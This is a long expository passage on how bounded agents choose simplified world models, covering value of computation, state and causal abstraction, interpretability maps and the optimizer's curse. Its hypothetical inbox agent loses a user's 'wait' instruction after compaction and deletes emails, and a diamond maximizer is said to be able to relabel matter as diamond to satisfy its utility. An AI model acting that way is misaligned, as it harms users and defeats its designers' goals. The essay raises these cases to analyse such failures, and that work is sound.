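An agent that changes models can't preserve everything either, so its designers have to decide which quantities it must preserve. Each may need its own safeguard, as the magnetic field did in *GRACE*. A session summary can record an agent's progress on a task but omit the user's restrictions.

The patch test suggests checking the switch by changing the description while the world stays the same. For the agent that sorts an inbox, a tester could trigger compaction when no new email or instruction has arrived. If the agent then deletes a message it would have kept a moment earlier, the switch has changed its behavior, much as a ghost force moves an atom. The tester should compare the agent's choices as well as the value it gives to its present situation, because the row of atoms had correct energies but wrong forces.

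Another useful test is to switch an agent to a coarse model and back, without letting it learn anything, and check whether it still values a plan the same. If the value rises from 5 to 6, the agent could appear to make progress just by switching repeatedly, just as molecules in AdResS can gain or lose energy by crossing the transition region.

Designers might also adjust a coarse utility function until the agent makes the same choices in a set of test cases as it does with the fine model. Agreement in those cases would show only that the adjustment had worked. To find out whether the coarse model represents the goal, they would need to test it on other choices, and again when the agent's circumstances change.

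## How should an agent with limited computing power decide how much detail to use?

In the Goals algorithm, the user chooses how much error to tolerate. A bounded agent has to decide for itself when more detail is worth the extra computation. Ho and colleagues score a simplified model c by its *value of representation*:

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c).

Here π_c is the best plan according to the simplified model, U(π_c) is that plan's utility in the real task, and C(c) is the cost of using the model. The agent should use the model with the highest score.

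Suppose the cyclist who has to catch a train can plan with a list of main roads, a cycling map, or a survey that also shows every pothole and traffic light. The figures are invented.

| Model | Chance of catching the train | Cost of planning | Score if the train is worth 100 | Score if it is worth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main roads | 60% | 2 | 58 | 598 |
| Cycling map | 90% | 8 | 82 | 892 |
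| Survey | 95% | 20 | 75 | 930 |

On an ordinary day, the cycling map is the best choice. If the cyclist is on the way to an important interview and the train is worth 1,000 units, the survey is better, because it raises the chance of catching the train by 5 percentage points, which is worth 50 units and costs only 12 more. The survey is best whenever the train is worth more than 240 units, and the list of main roads is best when the train is worth less than 20.

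The table gives the chances of success in the real town. An agent using only the list of main roads might calculate a 99 percent chance, because the list leaves out most of what can delay a cyclist. If the agent trusted that figure, it would give the list a score of 97 when the train is worth 100. Neither of the other maps could score higher, even with a perfect plan.

### The value of one more computation

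An agent can also choose its level of detail one step at a time. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald defined the *value of computation* as how much a further computation is expected to improve the agent's decision, minus the loss from the time and resources it uses. The computation might simulate a plan again or refine part of the model. When no computation has a positive value, the agent stops thinking and acts. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to the 1960s, when I. J. Good proposed using it to control the search in chess programs.

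This version of one of their examples uses the cyclist. The usual route gets the cyclist to the train on time half the time. The new route does so either one third or two thirds of the time, with both rates equally likely. Catching the train is worth 1, so each route has an expected value of 0.5 before any simulation. The cyclist's phone can simulate a trip on the new route, with the same chance of being on time as a real trip.

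If the simulated trip is on time, the new route's expected value rises to 5/9. If it is late, the value falls to 4/9 and the cyclist takes the usual route, which is worth 1/2. The expected value after one simulation is therefore ½ × 5/9 + ½ × 1/2, or about 0.528. The simulation is worth running if doing so reduces the expected value by less than 0.028.

This calculation covers only the next computation. Hay and colleagues call such a rule *myopic* and show that it tends to stop too early. After one on-time trip, one more simulation can't improve the choice, because a late result would only make the two routes equal again. The myopic rule therefore stops. But two late results in a row would favor the usual route, and checking for them adds about 0.012 to the expected value of the choice. If each simulation subtracts 0.005, checking subtracts only about 0.007 on average, since the phone runs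 the second of these simulations only if the first is late.

They also prove that, on average, the best rule uses no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. Knowing for certain how reliable the new route is would be worth 0.083, so the cyclist would run at most about 17 simulations on average. A single case can take more, and if on-time and late results keep alternating, the total cost of the simulations may exceed what the decision is worth.

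### Deciding how much to think also takes thought

Calculating the value of a computation is itself a computation, and the agent would have to decide whether that one is worth the computing power it uses. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, illustrates the regress with someone saving for retirement, who must choose how much to save, a way of choosing the amount, a way of choosing that way, and so on. Each level takes more computation to solve than the one below, and the benefits soon diminish. According to *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015), deciding optimally how long to plan takes appreciably more computation than solving the planning problem.

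Choosing a simplified model has the same difficulty. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, point out that scoring a simplification exactly requires simulating the full environment. An agent with enough computing power to do this doesn't need to simplify.

Some theorists try to end the regress by proving that the levels converge to a limit, or that every level above a certain point leads to the same action. Thorstad doubts that such long hierarchies have much to do with the problems bounded agents face, and prefers to judge an action separately from the deliberation that produced it.

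Designers usually end the regress by using little computation for the higher-level decision and accepting an imperfect answer. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) argues that some reasoning about how to reason can still be better than none. An agent can use an indicator that is quick to compute, such as the adjoint-weighted residuals of a coarse solution or the rate at which its plan has recently been improving. It can also look only one step ahead, although this causes errors. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989) showed that the one-step assumption does not hold in general. Yet their Othello program soundly beat a standard search program that evaluated positions in the same way, and it examined significantly fewer positions.

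A third option is to learn a policy for thinking from many similar problems. *Learning to select computations* (2017) treats the agent's beliefs as states and its computations as actions, so ordinary learning methods apply. The information from further thought is worth at least the one-step gain and at most the value of perfect information (0.028 and 0.083 for the cyclist), and the paper's algorithm learns where between these bounds to place its estimate. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the value of computation to language models, which can also reason for longer than a question requires.

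A learned policy moves most of the computation to training, but it depends on new problems resembling those it was trained on. If the stakes suddenly rise from 100 to 1,000, a policy trained only on ordinary days may keep using the cycling map.

### A price on information

Pedro Ortega, Daniel Braun, Tim Genewein and colleagues developed a version of the trade-off that needs no list of maps or computations and instead penalizes the agent for the information it uses. *An Information-theoretic On-line Learning Principle for Specialization in Hierarchical Decision-Making Systems* (2019) gives a form in which the agent starts with a habit p(a), the probability it assigns to action a before it looks at the situation. After seeing situation s, it acts with probabilities p(a|s). The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p(a|s) from p(a), which measures how far the agent departs from its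 habit.

If the agent also has the best possible habit, the average cost equals the mutual information I(S; A) between situation and action. The agent then maximizes

E[U(s, a)] − λ I(S; A),

where E is the average over situations and actions, and λ is the price of one bit of information in units of utility. The best policy is

p(a|s) = p(a) × 2^(U(s, a)/λ) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. As the price approaches zero, the agent always takes the best action for the exact situation. At a very high price, it follows the same habit in every situation.

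Suppose an agent sorts four equally common kinds of email (urgent work, routine work, newsletters and advertisements) into four folders, one for each kind. Putting an email in the correct folder scores 10. Confusing urgent work with routine work, or newsletters with advertisements, scores 8, and any other mistake scores 0.

| Price per bit | Correct folder | Other folder of the same type | Either remaining folder | Information used |
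|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | 6% | almost never | 1.68 bits |
| 2 | 64% | 32% | 4% | 0.84 bits |
| 20 | 30% | 28% | 42% | 0.02 bits |

When the penalty for processing information is lowest, the agent uses about four categories. At a penalty of 2, it often confuses urgent with routine work but rarely confuses work with advertising, so it has roughly two categories. At a penalty of 20, it hardly looks at the email. As the penalty rises, the agent first blurs the distinctions that affect utility least. Nobody has to specify the categories in advance, because each one is a group of situations that the agent treats alike. *Hierarchical State Abstractions for Decision-Making Problems with Computational Constraints* (2017) extends this result to sequences of decisions.

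The theory is very general because a single penalty weight can stand for time, memory or energy. But *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) notes that the theory doesn't explain where the penalties come from. A designer still has to find the right weight for a particular machine, and mutual information may be a poor measure of that machine's running time.

### How people simplify a maze

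Ho and colleagues tested whether people simplify problems in the way that maximizes the value of representation. They used mazes on an 11-by-11 grid with a start, a goal, fixed walls in the center and several obstacles. Their model, called *value-guided construal*, applies a penalty of 1 unit for each step before the goal and for each obstacle the planner keeps in mind.

A maze with seven obstacles has 128 possible simplifications, one for each set of obstacles that could be included. For each one, the program finds the best plan, scores it in the full maze and subtracts the number of obstacles included. It then gives higher-scoring simplifications a higher probability and uses these probabilities to calculate how likely each obstacle is to be in mind. An obstacle far from the best path can still matter if it blocks what would otherwise be a shorter route.

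The researchers analyzed nine measures from 825 people recruited online. After finishing a maze, some participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. Others saw two obstacles and had to say which one had been in the maze and how confident they were. In another version, the screen hid each obstacle until the participant moved the mouse over it, so the researchers could record which ones people inspected and for how long.

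The model helped to predict all nine measures, even after the researchers accounted for ten other predictors. These included an obstacle's distance from the start, the goal and the path, and how often standard search programs ran into it. By including the search programs, the researchers tested the rival explanation that people notice some obstacles merely as a by-product of searching for a route.

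The researchers removed each predictor in turn and measured how much the fit worsened on the Akaike information criterion, which penalizes unnecessary predictors. In mazes designed to separate the explanations, removing value-guided construal worsened the fit for recall accuracy by 112 points, while removing any other predictor worsened it by at most 6. In the first experiment, however, removing distance from the participant's path as a predictor worsened the fit by 1,080 points, compared with 499 for value-guided construal.

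Participants might also have remembered obstacles just from looking at the maze or moving through it, so the researchers used two control groups. One saw the same patterns for the same length of time while watching for a red dot. The other followed a trail of "breadcrumbs" along an earlier participant's path. The model still helped predict what the planners remembered after the researchers accounted for both groups' answers.

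These results concern which obstacles people represent. Ho and colleagues leave open how people find a good simplification. Their program tries every possible simplification, which is feasible for seven obstacles, but 20 obstacles would have more than a million.

### Building the model while planning

Chen and colleagues propose that people build a simplification as they plan, without comparing alternatives. In their *Just-in-Time* model, the planner starts with only the start, the goal and the central walls, and plans a path. It then simulates following the path and checks each step against the visible maze. If an obstacle is in the way, the planner adds it to its representation and plans again from there. Objects that haven't mattered for some time may drop out of memory.

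The researchers reanalyzed all nine experiments in the maze study. For recall, the two models did about equally well, with correlations of 0.95 for Just-in-Time and 0.93 for value-guided construal. In the two experiments with hidden obstacles, Just-in-Time did clearly better, with correlations of 0.88 versus 0.65 and 0.95 versus 0.74.

A new experiment distinguished the models more clearly. Participants predicted which of five sections of the floor a ball would land in after bouncing off several objects. Some objects were certain to touch the ball but didn't affect which section it landed in. Others had a large effect on where it landed, but the ball hit them only about half the time. Value-guided construal predicts that people will better remember the objects that affect the landing section, while Just-in-Time predicts that they will better remember the objects the ball is certain to touch.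 People's memories correlated with the predictions of Just-in-Time at 0.84 and with those of value-guided construal at −0.65.

Just-in-Time also needs less computation. In 40 random mazes, it gave the best balance of path length, computation and memory under most weightings of the three. Value-guided construal did best only when computation had no weight and memory had little. When computation had a high weight and memory a low one, planning with every obstacle did best. But the mazes and the ball task both favor Just-in-Time, because the whole scene stays visible and objects affect only what is close to them.

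In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* (2026), da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues base their challenge on the limits of visual attention. They reanalyzed two of the maze datasets and tested 35 new participants. People were more aware of an obstacle, even one irrelevant to the route, if they were also aware of its neighbors. Averaging each obstacle's predicted importance with that of its neighbors within three squares improved the model's fit in all three datasets, though in the new data it helped only when the relevant obstacles were on both sides of the maze.

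Participants in the new experiment were also faster on trials where their awareness departed further from the value-guided prediction, which is odd if that prediction describes the best way to simplify. However, they solved 95 percent of the mazes quickly and almost optimally, so there was little variation in performance to explain. A reviewer suggested that people simply trace the route with their attention, but da Silva Castanheira and colleagues replied that participants often noticed obstacles far from the route.

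Other work supports the broader claim that people adjust detail to the task. Across the three perception experiments in *Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), success depended increasingly on knowing how likely each answer was. The model that best fitted people's behavior changed from one in which they kept only the most probable answer, to one in which they kept the two most probable, to one in which they kept the probabilities of all the answers.

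In *What Is Worth Representing*, Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) let 70 people choose how finely to observe flasks in a game about cause and effect. Finer observations distinguished more values but were noisier. Participants chose the medium level on 43 percent of decisions, the fine level on 38 percent and the coarse level on 19 percent. Those who used the medium level more often tended to reach more goals, but the correlation was weak (0.24) and doesn't show that using the medium level caused their success.

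The same researchers simulated agents that choose a level of detail by how much it expands what they can later model and achieve. Even when a single observation was most reliable at the coarse level, agents allowed 1,000 experiments per task chose the fine level on 91 percent of decisions, because they could average out the noise. Agents allowed only 20 experiments chose the coarse level on 59 percent of decisions. The best level of detail depends on how much data an agent can collect as well as on the stakes.

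### Rare details and lost goals

An agent that could calculate the value of representation would often avoid losing track of its goals. A summary that drops the instruction to wait leads to unwanted deletions, which lower U(π_c) by far more than the memory saved by leaving out a few words is worth. But the agent has to estimate U(π_c) with some model. If it uses the summary as that model, no deletion appears to break a rule, so leaving out the instruction seems harmless.

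Just-in-Time planning doesn't solve this problem. The planner finds a wall when its imagined path runs into it, but an agent can plan to delete an email without running into the user's instruction to wait. To catch the conflict, the agent would have to check each planned action against the full record of what the user said, as the maze planner checks each step against the visible maze.

The choice is harder when a detail rarely matters but matters greatly when it does. Suppose one email in 1,000 is a legal notice, deleting it would do 900 units of harm, and checking each email for legal notices takes computation worth 1 unit. Skipping the check would do an average of 0.9 units of harm per email, so the rule drops the check. This is correct if the user cares only about the average. But if the user meant "never delete a legal notice", the agent has treated a firm requirement as something to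 trade away.

An error in the estimate can also change the decision. If the loss were 1,100 instead of 900, the agent should keep the check. An agent that learns from experience may estimate the benefit of checking as zero, because there is a 61 percent chance that 500 emails include no legal notice.

The information-theoretic rule, by contrast, would have the agent keep this detail. Separating such rare notices from other email takes an average of only 0.011 bits, which subtracts about 0.02 units at a penalty of 2 units per bit. However, the formula counts only the information used to act differently when a notice arrives. It leaves out the 999 checks that find nothing, which may account for most of the computation on a real machine.

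A designer can exempt some details from the trade-off, for example by attaching the user's constraints to every summary, but this protects only the details someone has identified as important. Dai and colleagues report a failure of this kind in a program that builds a library of concepts for planning in simple grid worlds. A language model proposes concepts, and the program keeps those that help it reach a set of test goals.

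One later task required placing one object next to another and a third next to a fourth. None of the test goals had involved a relation between two objects, so the concept "next to" could not earn credit even when the language model proposed it. This program and all the methods it was compared with succeeded less than 15 percent of the time on that task.

The rule fails completely for the diamond maximizer. Every plan scores zero in its nuclear model, so simplifications differ only in how much computation they need, C(c), and the agent would choose whichever needs the least.

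## Which simplifications leave plans and actions valid?

A simplification that is safe for scoring outcomes may be unsafe for choosing actions. One of the maps for the agent that sorts an inbox dropped the user's instruction only for emails the agent had kept, and it passed the equal-utility test. But deleting a kept email leads to a state worth 1 if the user gave the go-ahead and −9 if the user said to wait, and an agent planning with this map can't tell which instruction the user gave.

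### Which states can a planner merge?

Researchers usually study this question in a *Markov decision process*, a model of repeated choice. It consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each action in each state. A reward t steps ahead has weight γᵗ, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A *policy* assigns an action to each state. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the expected total discounted reward if the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards.

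*Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, restates five rules from their earlier work for merging states. The strictest is *bisimulation*, which merges two states only if every action earns the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each merged group. De Blanc uses bisimulation to match the states of two different models. The other rules compare only values or best actions.

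| Merge two states if they have the same | Is the best plan in the merged model also best in the full one? | Does learning by trial and error find the best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions (bisimulation) | Yes | Yes |
| Action values under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| Action values under the best policy | Yes | Yes |
| Best action, with the same value | Yes | Yes, though the estimates may never settle |
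| Best action | Not always | Not always |

In an example from the paper, an agent moves around a small grid and can also change a color and a counter, each with d possible settings. Changing the color has a penalty that depends on the current color, changing the counter has a fixed penalty, and neither change is ever worth making. If the agent merges states only when each action has the same value in all of them, it can ignore the counter but not the color, because the value of changing the color depends on the current color. If it merges states that share the same best action and the same value for that action, it can ignore both. With d = 100, the first rule leaves 100 states for each position on the grid and the second leaves one.

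The last rule fails because two states can have the same best action but different values. Suppose a cyclist can take a road to junction A, which takes 2 units of effort, or a road to junction B, which takes 1. At both junctions the best action is to go straight on, which is worth 10 at A and 2 at B. The cyclist should choose A, for a net value of 8. But if the model merges the junctions, both roads seem to lead to the same place, so the cyclist takes the easier road to B and gets a net value of 1.

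### How much does approximate merging lose?

Two states are rarely exactly alike, so Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, allow small differences. One of their rules merges states if, for every action, their action values under the best policy differ by at most ε. The agent finds the best policy in the merged model and follows it in the full one. With rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that it loses at most

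2ε / (1 − γ)².

The bound of 2ε/(1 − γ)² holds however the merged model weights the states it averages together. Errors in the merged model add up over future steps, so its action values can be wrong by as much as ε/(1 − γ). The agent may overrate one action by that amount and underrate another by the same amount, which gives the factor of 2. It can repeat the mistake at every step, which gives the second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

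The guarantee weakens quickly as the agent looks further ahead:

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest possible total reward | 10 | 100 |
| Largest possible loss according to the bound, if ε = 0.01 | 2 | 200 |
| ε at which the bound becomes meaningless | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| The same ε as a share of the highest total | 0.5% | 0.005% |

At γ = 0.9, the agent loses at most a fifth of the highest possible total. At γ = 0.99, the same ε gives no useful guarantee, because the bound on the loss is 200 and the most an agent could earn is 100. These are worst-case bounds, and an actual agent may lose much less.

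For approximate bisimulation, where rewards and transition probabilities may differ by ε, the bound is weaker still and grows with the number of states. With 100 states and γ = 0.9, it is about 180,000ε, so it is informative only if ε is below about 1/18,000. The rule's advantage is that the agent can compare rewards and transitions before solving the problem, whereas it often has to find the best policy before it can compare optimal action values exactly.

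Both rules compare states one by one, no matter how rare each state is, so an agent using either rule with a small ε would keep legal notices separate from other email even if only one message in 1,000 was a notice.

### Models that predict only value

A planner can also simplify the rules of cause and effect. It evaluates a policy by repeating a *Bellman update*, which adds the immediate reward in each state to the discounted average value of the states that may come next. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) calls two models *value equivalent* if this update gives the same result in both, for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions that assign values to states.

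Suppose a road leads to a lake half the time and to a forest the other half. The agent values the lake at 6 and the forest at 2, so taking the road is worth 4 on average. A model in which the road always leads to a village worth 4 is wrong about where every trip ends, but it gives the right average value. If several models are value equivalent to the real environment, the agent can use whichever needs the least memory or computation.

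A program with limited capacity usually fits a model by choosing the one that makes the observed transitions most probable. Grimm and colleagues also prove that this method can choose a model that is not value equivalent to the environment, even if the program could have represented one that is. They argue that value equivalence helps explain the success of systems such as MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a learned model.

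The disadvantage appears when the goal changes. Suppose a second goal makes the village worth 10 and the lake and forest worth nothing. The simplified model predicts that the road is worth 10, when it is actually worth 0. Such models can disregard whatever is unrelated to the task, which *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) counts as an advantage. But the next task may depend on what the model disregarded, and the agent can't recover that from the model alone.

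Each further goal leaves fewer models to choose from. For example, a world with 10 states and 4 actions has 400 transition probabilities. Grimm and colleagues prove an upper bound on the degrees of freedom left in choosing a model. If the chosen policies are varied enough to test every action in every state, this bound starts at 400 and falls by 40 with each value function that is not a linear combination of earlier ones. After ten such functions, only the true transition probabilities are left.

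Walsh and colleagues prepare for several goals by having a program solve a sample of tasks and note which variables each one needs. The program then keeps every variable that at least one of those tasks needed. They prove that four of the five merging rules still give optimal plans on new tasks if the sample is large enough. If the sample is small or a new task is unusual, the program may have discarded a variable that the task needs. Similarly, the concept "next to" could receive no credit in a program whose test goals never involved it.

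### What success at many goals requires

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents need world models*, start from an agent that already succeeds at many goals and ask what it must have learned. Their goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, or choices between such sequences. The agent achieves each goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. They prove that anyone who can observe how the agent responds to different goals can work out the transition probabilities of its environment. If the true probability of a transition is P, the estimate is wrong by at most

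√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof uses choices between incompatible goals. Suppose pressing a button opens a door 70 percent of the time. An experimenter asks the agent to choose one of two goals for the next 100 presses, either that the door opens at most k times or that it opens more than k times. A competent agent chooses the second goal when k is small and the first when k is large. It switches when k is close to 70, so the experimenter can estimate the probability from the value of k at which the agent switches.

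For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 if n is 101 and 0.0075 if n is 10,001. The error can be larger relative to the probability when events are rare. For P = 0.001 and n = 101, the bound is about 0.005, or five times the probability itself, so a fairly competent agent might not know that the event can happen. The bound drops below 0.001 only when the agent can handle sequences of more than about 2,200 subgoals.

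Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals at every sequence length, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes are an exception. The researchers prove that such an agent's choices need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities.

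The theorem covers only environments that the agent observes completely. It also shows only that the agent's behavior contains the information in an accurate model, not that the agent plans with one.

The theorem is compatible with value equivalence, because a very distorted model can be good enough for an agent with one goal but not for an agent with many long goals. It also doesn't require the finest possible model, since it concerns transitions between the states used to define the goals. If every goal concerned only streets, and knowing the current street were enough to predict the next one, a cyclist would need an accurate model of streets but could ignore the cycle lanes.

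### Abstractions built around skills

Designers can also build an abstraction that preserves the effects of a fixed set of skills. This demands less than modeling everything and is more flexible than building an abstraction for a single goal. In *Learning Abstract World Models for Value-preserving Planning with Options*, Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris call an abstraction *dynamics-preserving* if the coarse state is as informative as the fine one about whether a skill can start and where it will lead. They prove that the agent can simulate its skills accurately in the coarse model if and only if the abstraction has this property. They leave rewards out of the definition so that the agent can reuse the model for different tasks.

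Their program learns the abstraction by keeping the information that best predicts what each skill will do. They also bound the resulting error in a policy's value. Suppose the rewards are exact and lie between 0 and 1, and the predicted probabilities for each skill are off by a total of 0.01. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.9 and the maximum possible value is 10. At γ = 0.99, the bound is 99 and the maximum is 100. In tests on a pinball game seen as raw pixels and on mazes for a simulated four-legged robot, the agent needed less experience when it used the learned models.

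*Efficient Exploration and Discriminative World Model Learning with an Object-Centric Abstraction* (GX-Chen, Marino and Fergus, 2025) measures how much experience a similar approach can save, though this approach isn't guaranteed to preserve value. The tests used simple crafting games and MiniHack, a set of dungeon games that are hard to explore. The coarse state is a list of items with one attribute each, such as a potion that is "in inventory". A coarse action names an item and a new attribute for it, and the program uses a ready-made skill to attempt the change. The program learns how likely each change is to succeed, then looks for the sequence of changes most likely to reach the goal.

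All the main methods in the comparison used this abstraction. PPO, a standard method that learns no model, needed about 10 million frames of play. Dreamer-v3, a leading method that learns a model, needed hundreds of thousands, and the new program needed about a tenth as many as Dreamer-v3. Several methods that played the dungeon games without the abstraction did poorly even after 50 million steps, so much of the benefit came from the abstraction.

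The researchers also let agents explore a practice dungeon for 200,000 frames with no task. Their program transferred what it had learned to new games, but after the same kind of practice, Dreamer-v3 earned no meaningful reward in the time allowed.

In the main tests, however, the researchers gave the agent the map from the screen to the list of items. In a separate test, a program learned the map from labeled examples. The agent can pursue any goal that can be written as a combination of items and attributes, but it can't pursue a goal such as "stay out of the north corridor" unless someone adds an attribute for it.

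### When is a coarse action well defined?

All the agents so far choose among actions they can carry out directly. A coarse model can also include less specific actions, such as "lower the patient's total cholesterol", which a doctor could do in several ways with different results.

In a causal model, a rule determines each variable from other variables and chance. An *intervention* overrides the rule and sets the variable to a chosen value. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, give a condition for a fine and a coarse model to agree about interventions. Write ω(i) for the coarse version of a fine intervention i, with φ again as the abstraction map. For every permitted i,

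φ(result of i in the fine model) = result of ω(i) in the coarse model.

In a valid *causal abstraction*, acting and then coarsening gives the same result as coarsening and then acting. When someone heats a gas, for example, a physicist could work out the new motion of every molecule and calculate the temperature and pressure from that. If the coarse model is valid, reasoning directly about temperature and pressure gives the same answer.

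Total cholesterol fails this test. It is the sum of two kinds, LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which lowers it. Rubenstein and colleagues report that when researchers assigned patients to diets that changed their total cholesterol, some found that a higher total increased heart disease and others found that it reduced it. A diet that raises LDL and one that raises HDL can have the same effect on the total but opposite effects on the risk of heart disease.

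*Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives the example invented numbers, with each kind of cholesterol either high (1) or low (0). The probability of disease is 0.9 with high LDL and low HDL, and 0.1 with low LDL and high HDL. The total is 1 in both cases, so setting the total to 1 has no single effect on the probability of disease. More data would not help, because the effect depends on which diet the doctor uses.

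In the exact theory, the remedy is to merge only things that have the same effects. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) requires that the fine variables grouped into a coarse one "work the same way" under the permitted interventions. Bisimulation places a similar requirement on states.

### Approximate causal abstraction

An ambiguous action may still be predictable enough if people carry it out in only a few ways. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) therefore requires the modeler to state how someone will carry out each coarse action. If doctors change total cholesterol only through a few diets with similar effects on LDL and HDL, a model that replaces LDL and HDL with their total has less error than it would if doctors could use any diet.

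With the numbers above, the best single prediction for a model that has to cover every diet is a risk of 0.5, which can be wrong by up to 0.4. Suppose every permitted diet leaves 80 to 90 percent of patients with high LDL and low HDL, and the rest with low LDL and high HDL. The risk then lies between 0.74 and 0.82, so a prediction of 0.78 is wrong by at most 0.04. The model is just as coarse as before, but its maximum error is a tenth as large because doctors have fewer diets to choose from.

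*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) treats a coarse action as a random choice among the fine actions it covers. In its example, an analyst groups two insurance plans as "cheap", though one pays 90 percent of claims and the other pays 10 percent. The better plan makes up 80 percent of the cheap plans sold by one company and 20 percent of those sold by a second. A randomly chosen cheap plan therefore pays, on average, 74 percent of claims at the first company and 26 percent at the second. The coarse model can make both predictions without recording which plan a customer has.

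These predictions depend on the companies continuing to sell the same mix of plans. An agent that looks for the cheapest way to "buy a cheap plan" may always end up with the bad one, because by searching it can select cases where the average is wrong. Similarly, the average utility of "deleted" in the inbox would no longer be correct for an agent that began deleting emails without asking.

### Limits on the map

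Researchers also use causal abstraction to find out how neural networks work. They propose a simple algorithm and look for a map from the network's internal activity to the algorithm's variables. To test the map, they run the network on two inputs, take the activity that supposedly represents a variable in one run, and copy it into the other. If the output changes as the algorithm predicts, they count this as evidence that the network carries out the algorithm.

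Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this evidence means little if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. Under their assumptions, a suitable map exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm that solves it. The most important assumption is that each layer's activity still identifies the input uniquely. A sufficiently complicated map can then identify the input and compute the algorithm's variable itself, like a lookup table. They also assume that every layer can produce every possible output, so the map can always set the layer's activity to make the network give the answer the algorithm predicts.

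Their experiments show that a computer can find such maps. In one task, a language model reads about two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. Models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but those with 31 million and 70 million did not. With a complicated map, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained networks of every size. With a linear map, which can only rotate or reflect the network's activity before selecting part of it, the algorithm matched the largest model almost perfectly only after that model was fully trained.

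A second experiment used a small network that compares two pairs of inputs and reports whether both pairs match or both differ. Linear maps fitted the algorithm much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which might suggest that the network had finished using the algorithm's variables by then. With more complicated maps, the difference disappeared. These maps also reached over 80 percent accuracy on untrained networks.

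The theorem shows that a map exists, but not that a computer can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. One proposed algorithm stayed at about 50 percent accuracy with every type of map, apparently because even the most complicated maps tested were not powerful enough. But the successful maps for untrained networks also worked on held-out examples, so ordinary testing on new data would not have exposed the problem.

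Requiring a linear map avoids this problem but may miss real structure. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that small networks trained to repeat sequences can store them in clearly non-linear ways, but that nobody had yet found a non-linear causal variable in a large pretrained language model. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map should be. An analyst can at least fit the same kind of map to an untrained network. If it works equally well there, the match is not evidence of what the trained network has learned.

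A claim that a network represents a concept is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which maps were allowed. An auditor who reports that an agent still represents "the user said to wait" after compaction should state how complicated the map was. If the diamond maximizer could use any map from nuclear states to atomic ones, it could label any lump of matter as diamond and satisfy its old utility function without making diamonds.

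## Why does optimizing over a coarse model make its errors worse?

An engineer usually estimates a coarse model's error for one given design. A planner uses the model to compare many designs and keeps the one with the highest predicted value. That prediction can be high because the design is good or because its value is overestimated, so the search tends to select overestimated designs. The error for the chosen design can then be much larger than for the design the engineer checked.

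### The optimized wall

In the earlier wall, the poor conductor (conductivity 1) and the good one (conductivity 9) each filled half the thickness. Suppose a designer can now vary the poor conductor's share p from 10 to 50 percent and wants to maximize heat flow through the wall. A layer still cracks if its temperature gradient exceeds 1.5. The coarse model contains only the mean gradient, so the designer requires the mean to be at most 1.5.

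The effective conductivity is 9/(1 + 8p), so a mean gradient of 1.5 produces a heat flow of 13.5/(1 + 8p). The same heat crosses every layer, and the poor conductor's conductivity is 1, so its gradient is also 13.5/(1 + 8p).

| Share of poor conductor | Heat flow, and gradient in poor conductor, at a mean gradient of 1.5 | The same at a mean gradient of 0.83 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 30% | 4.0 | 2.2 |
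| 10% | 7.5 | 4.2 |

The optimizer picks 10 percent, where the gradient in the poor conductor is five times the limit. Picking the share at random would give an average gradient of about 4.3. The search does worse than chance because every increase in heat flow raises the hidden gradient by the same amount. If the designer applied the limit to each layer, no wall in this range could carry more than 1.5 units of heat. The apparent gain from 2.7 to 7.5 therefore comes entirely from overloading the poor conductor.

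Correcting the model at the original design does not solve the problem. Lowering the limit on the mean gradient to 0.83 prevents cracks when the shares are equal, but an optimizer that uses this limit still picks 10 percent, where the local gradient is 4.2.

The correction has to change with the design. *A new method for design of composite structures for strength and stiffness* (2008) does this with a "macrostress modulation function", which measures how strongly local stress fluctuates under a given large-scale stress. For the wall, the equivalent is the ratio of the highest local gradient to the mean, 9/(1 + 8p), which is 1.8 when p is 0.5 and 5 when p is 0.1. If the designer limits the mean gradient multiplied by this ratio, the wall doesn't crack at any value of p.

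### The optimizer's curse

A search can select for errors even if they are unrelated to the objective. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the option with the highest estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if each estimate is right on average.

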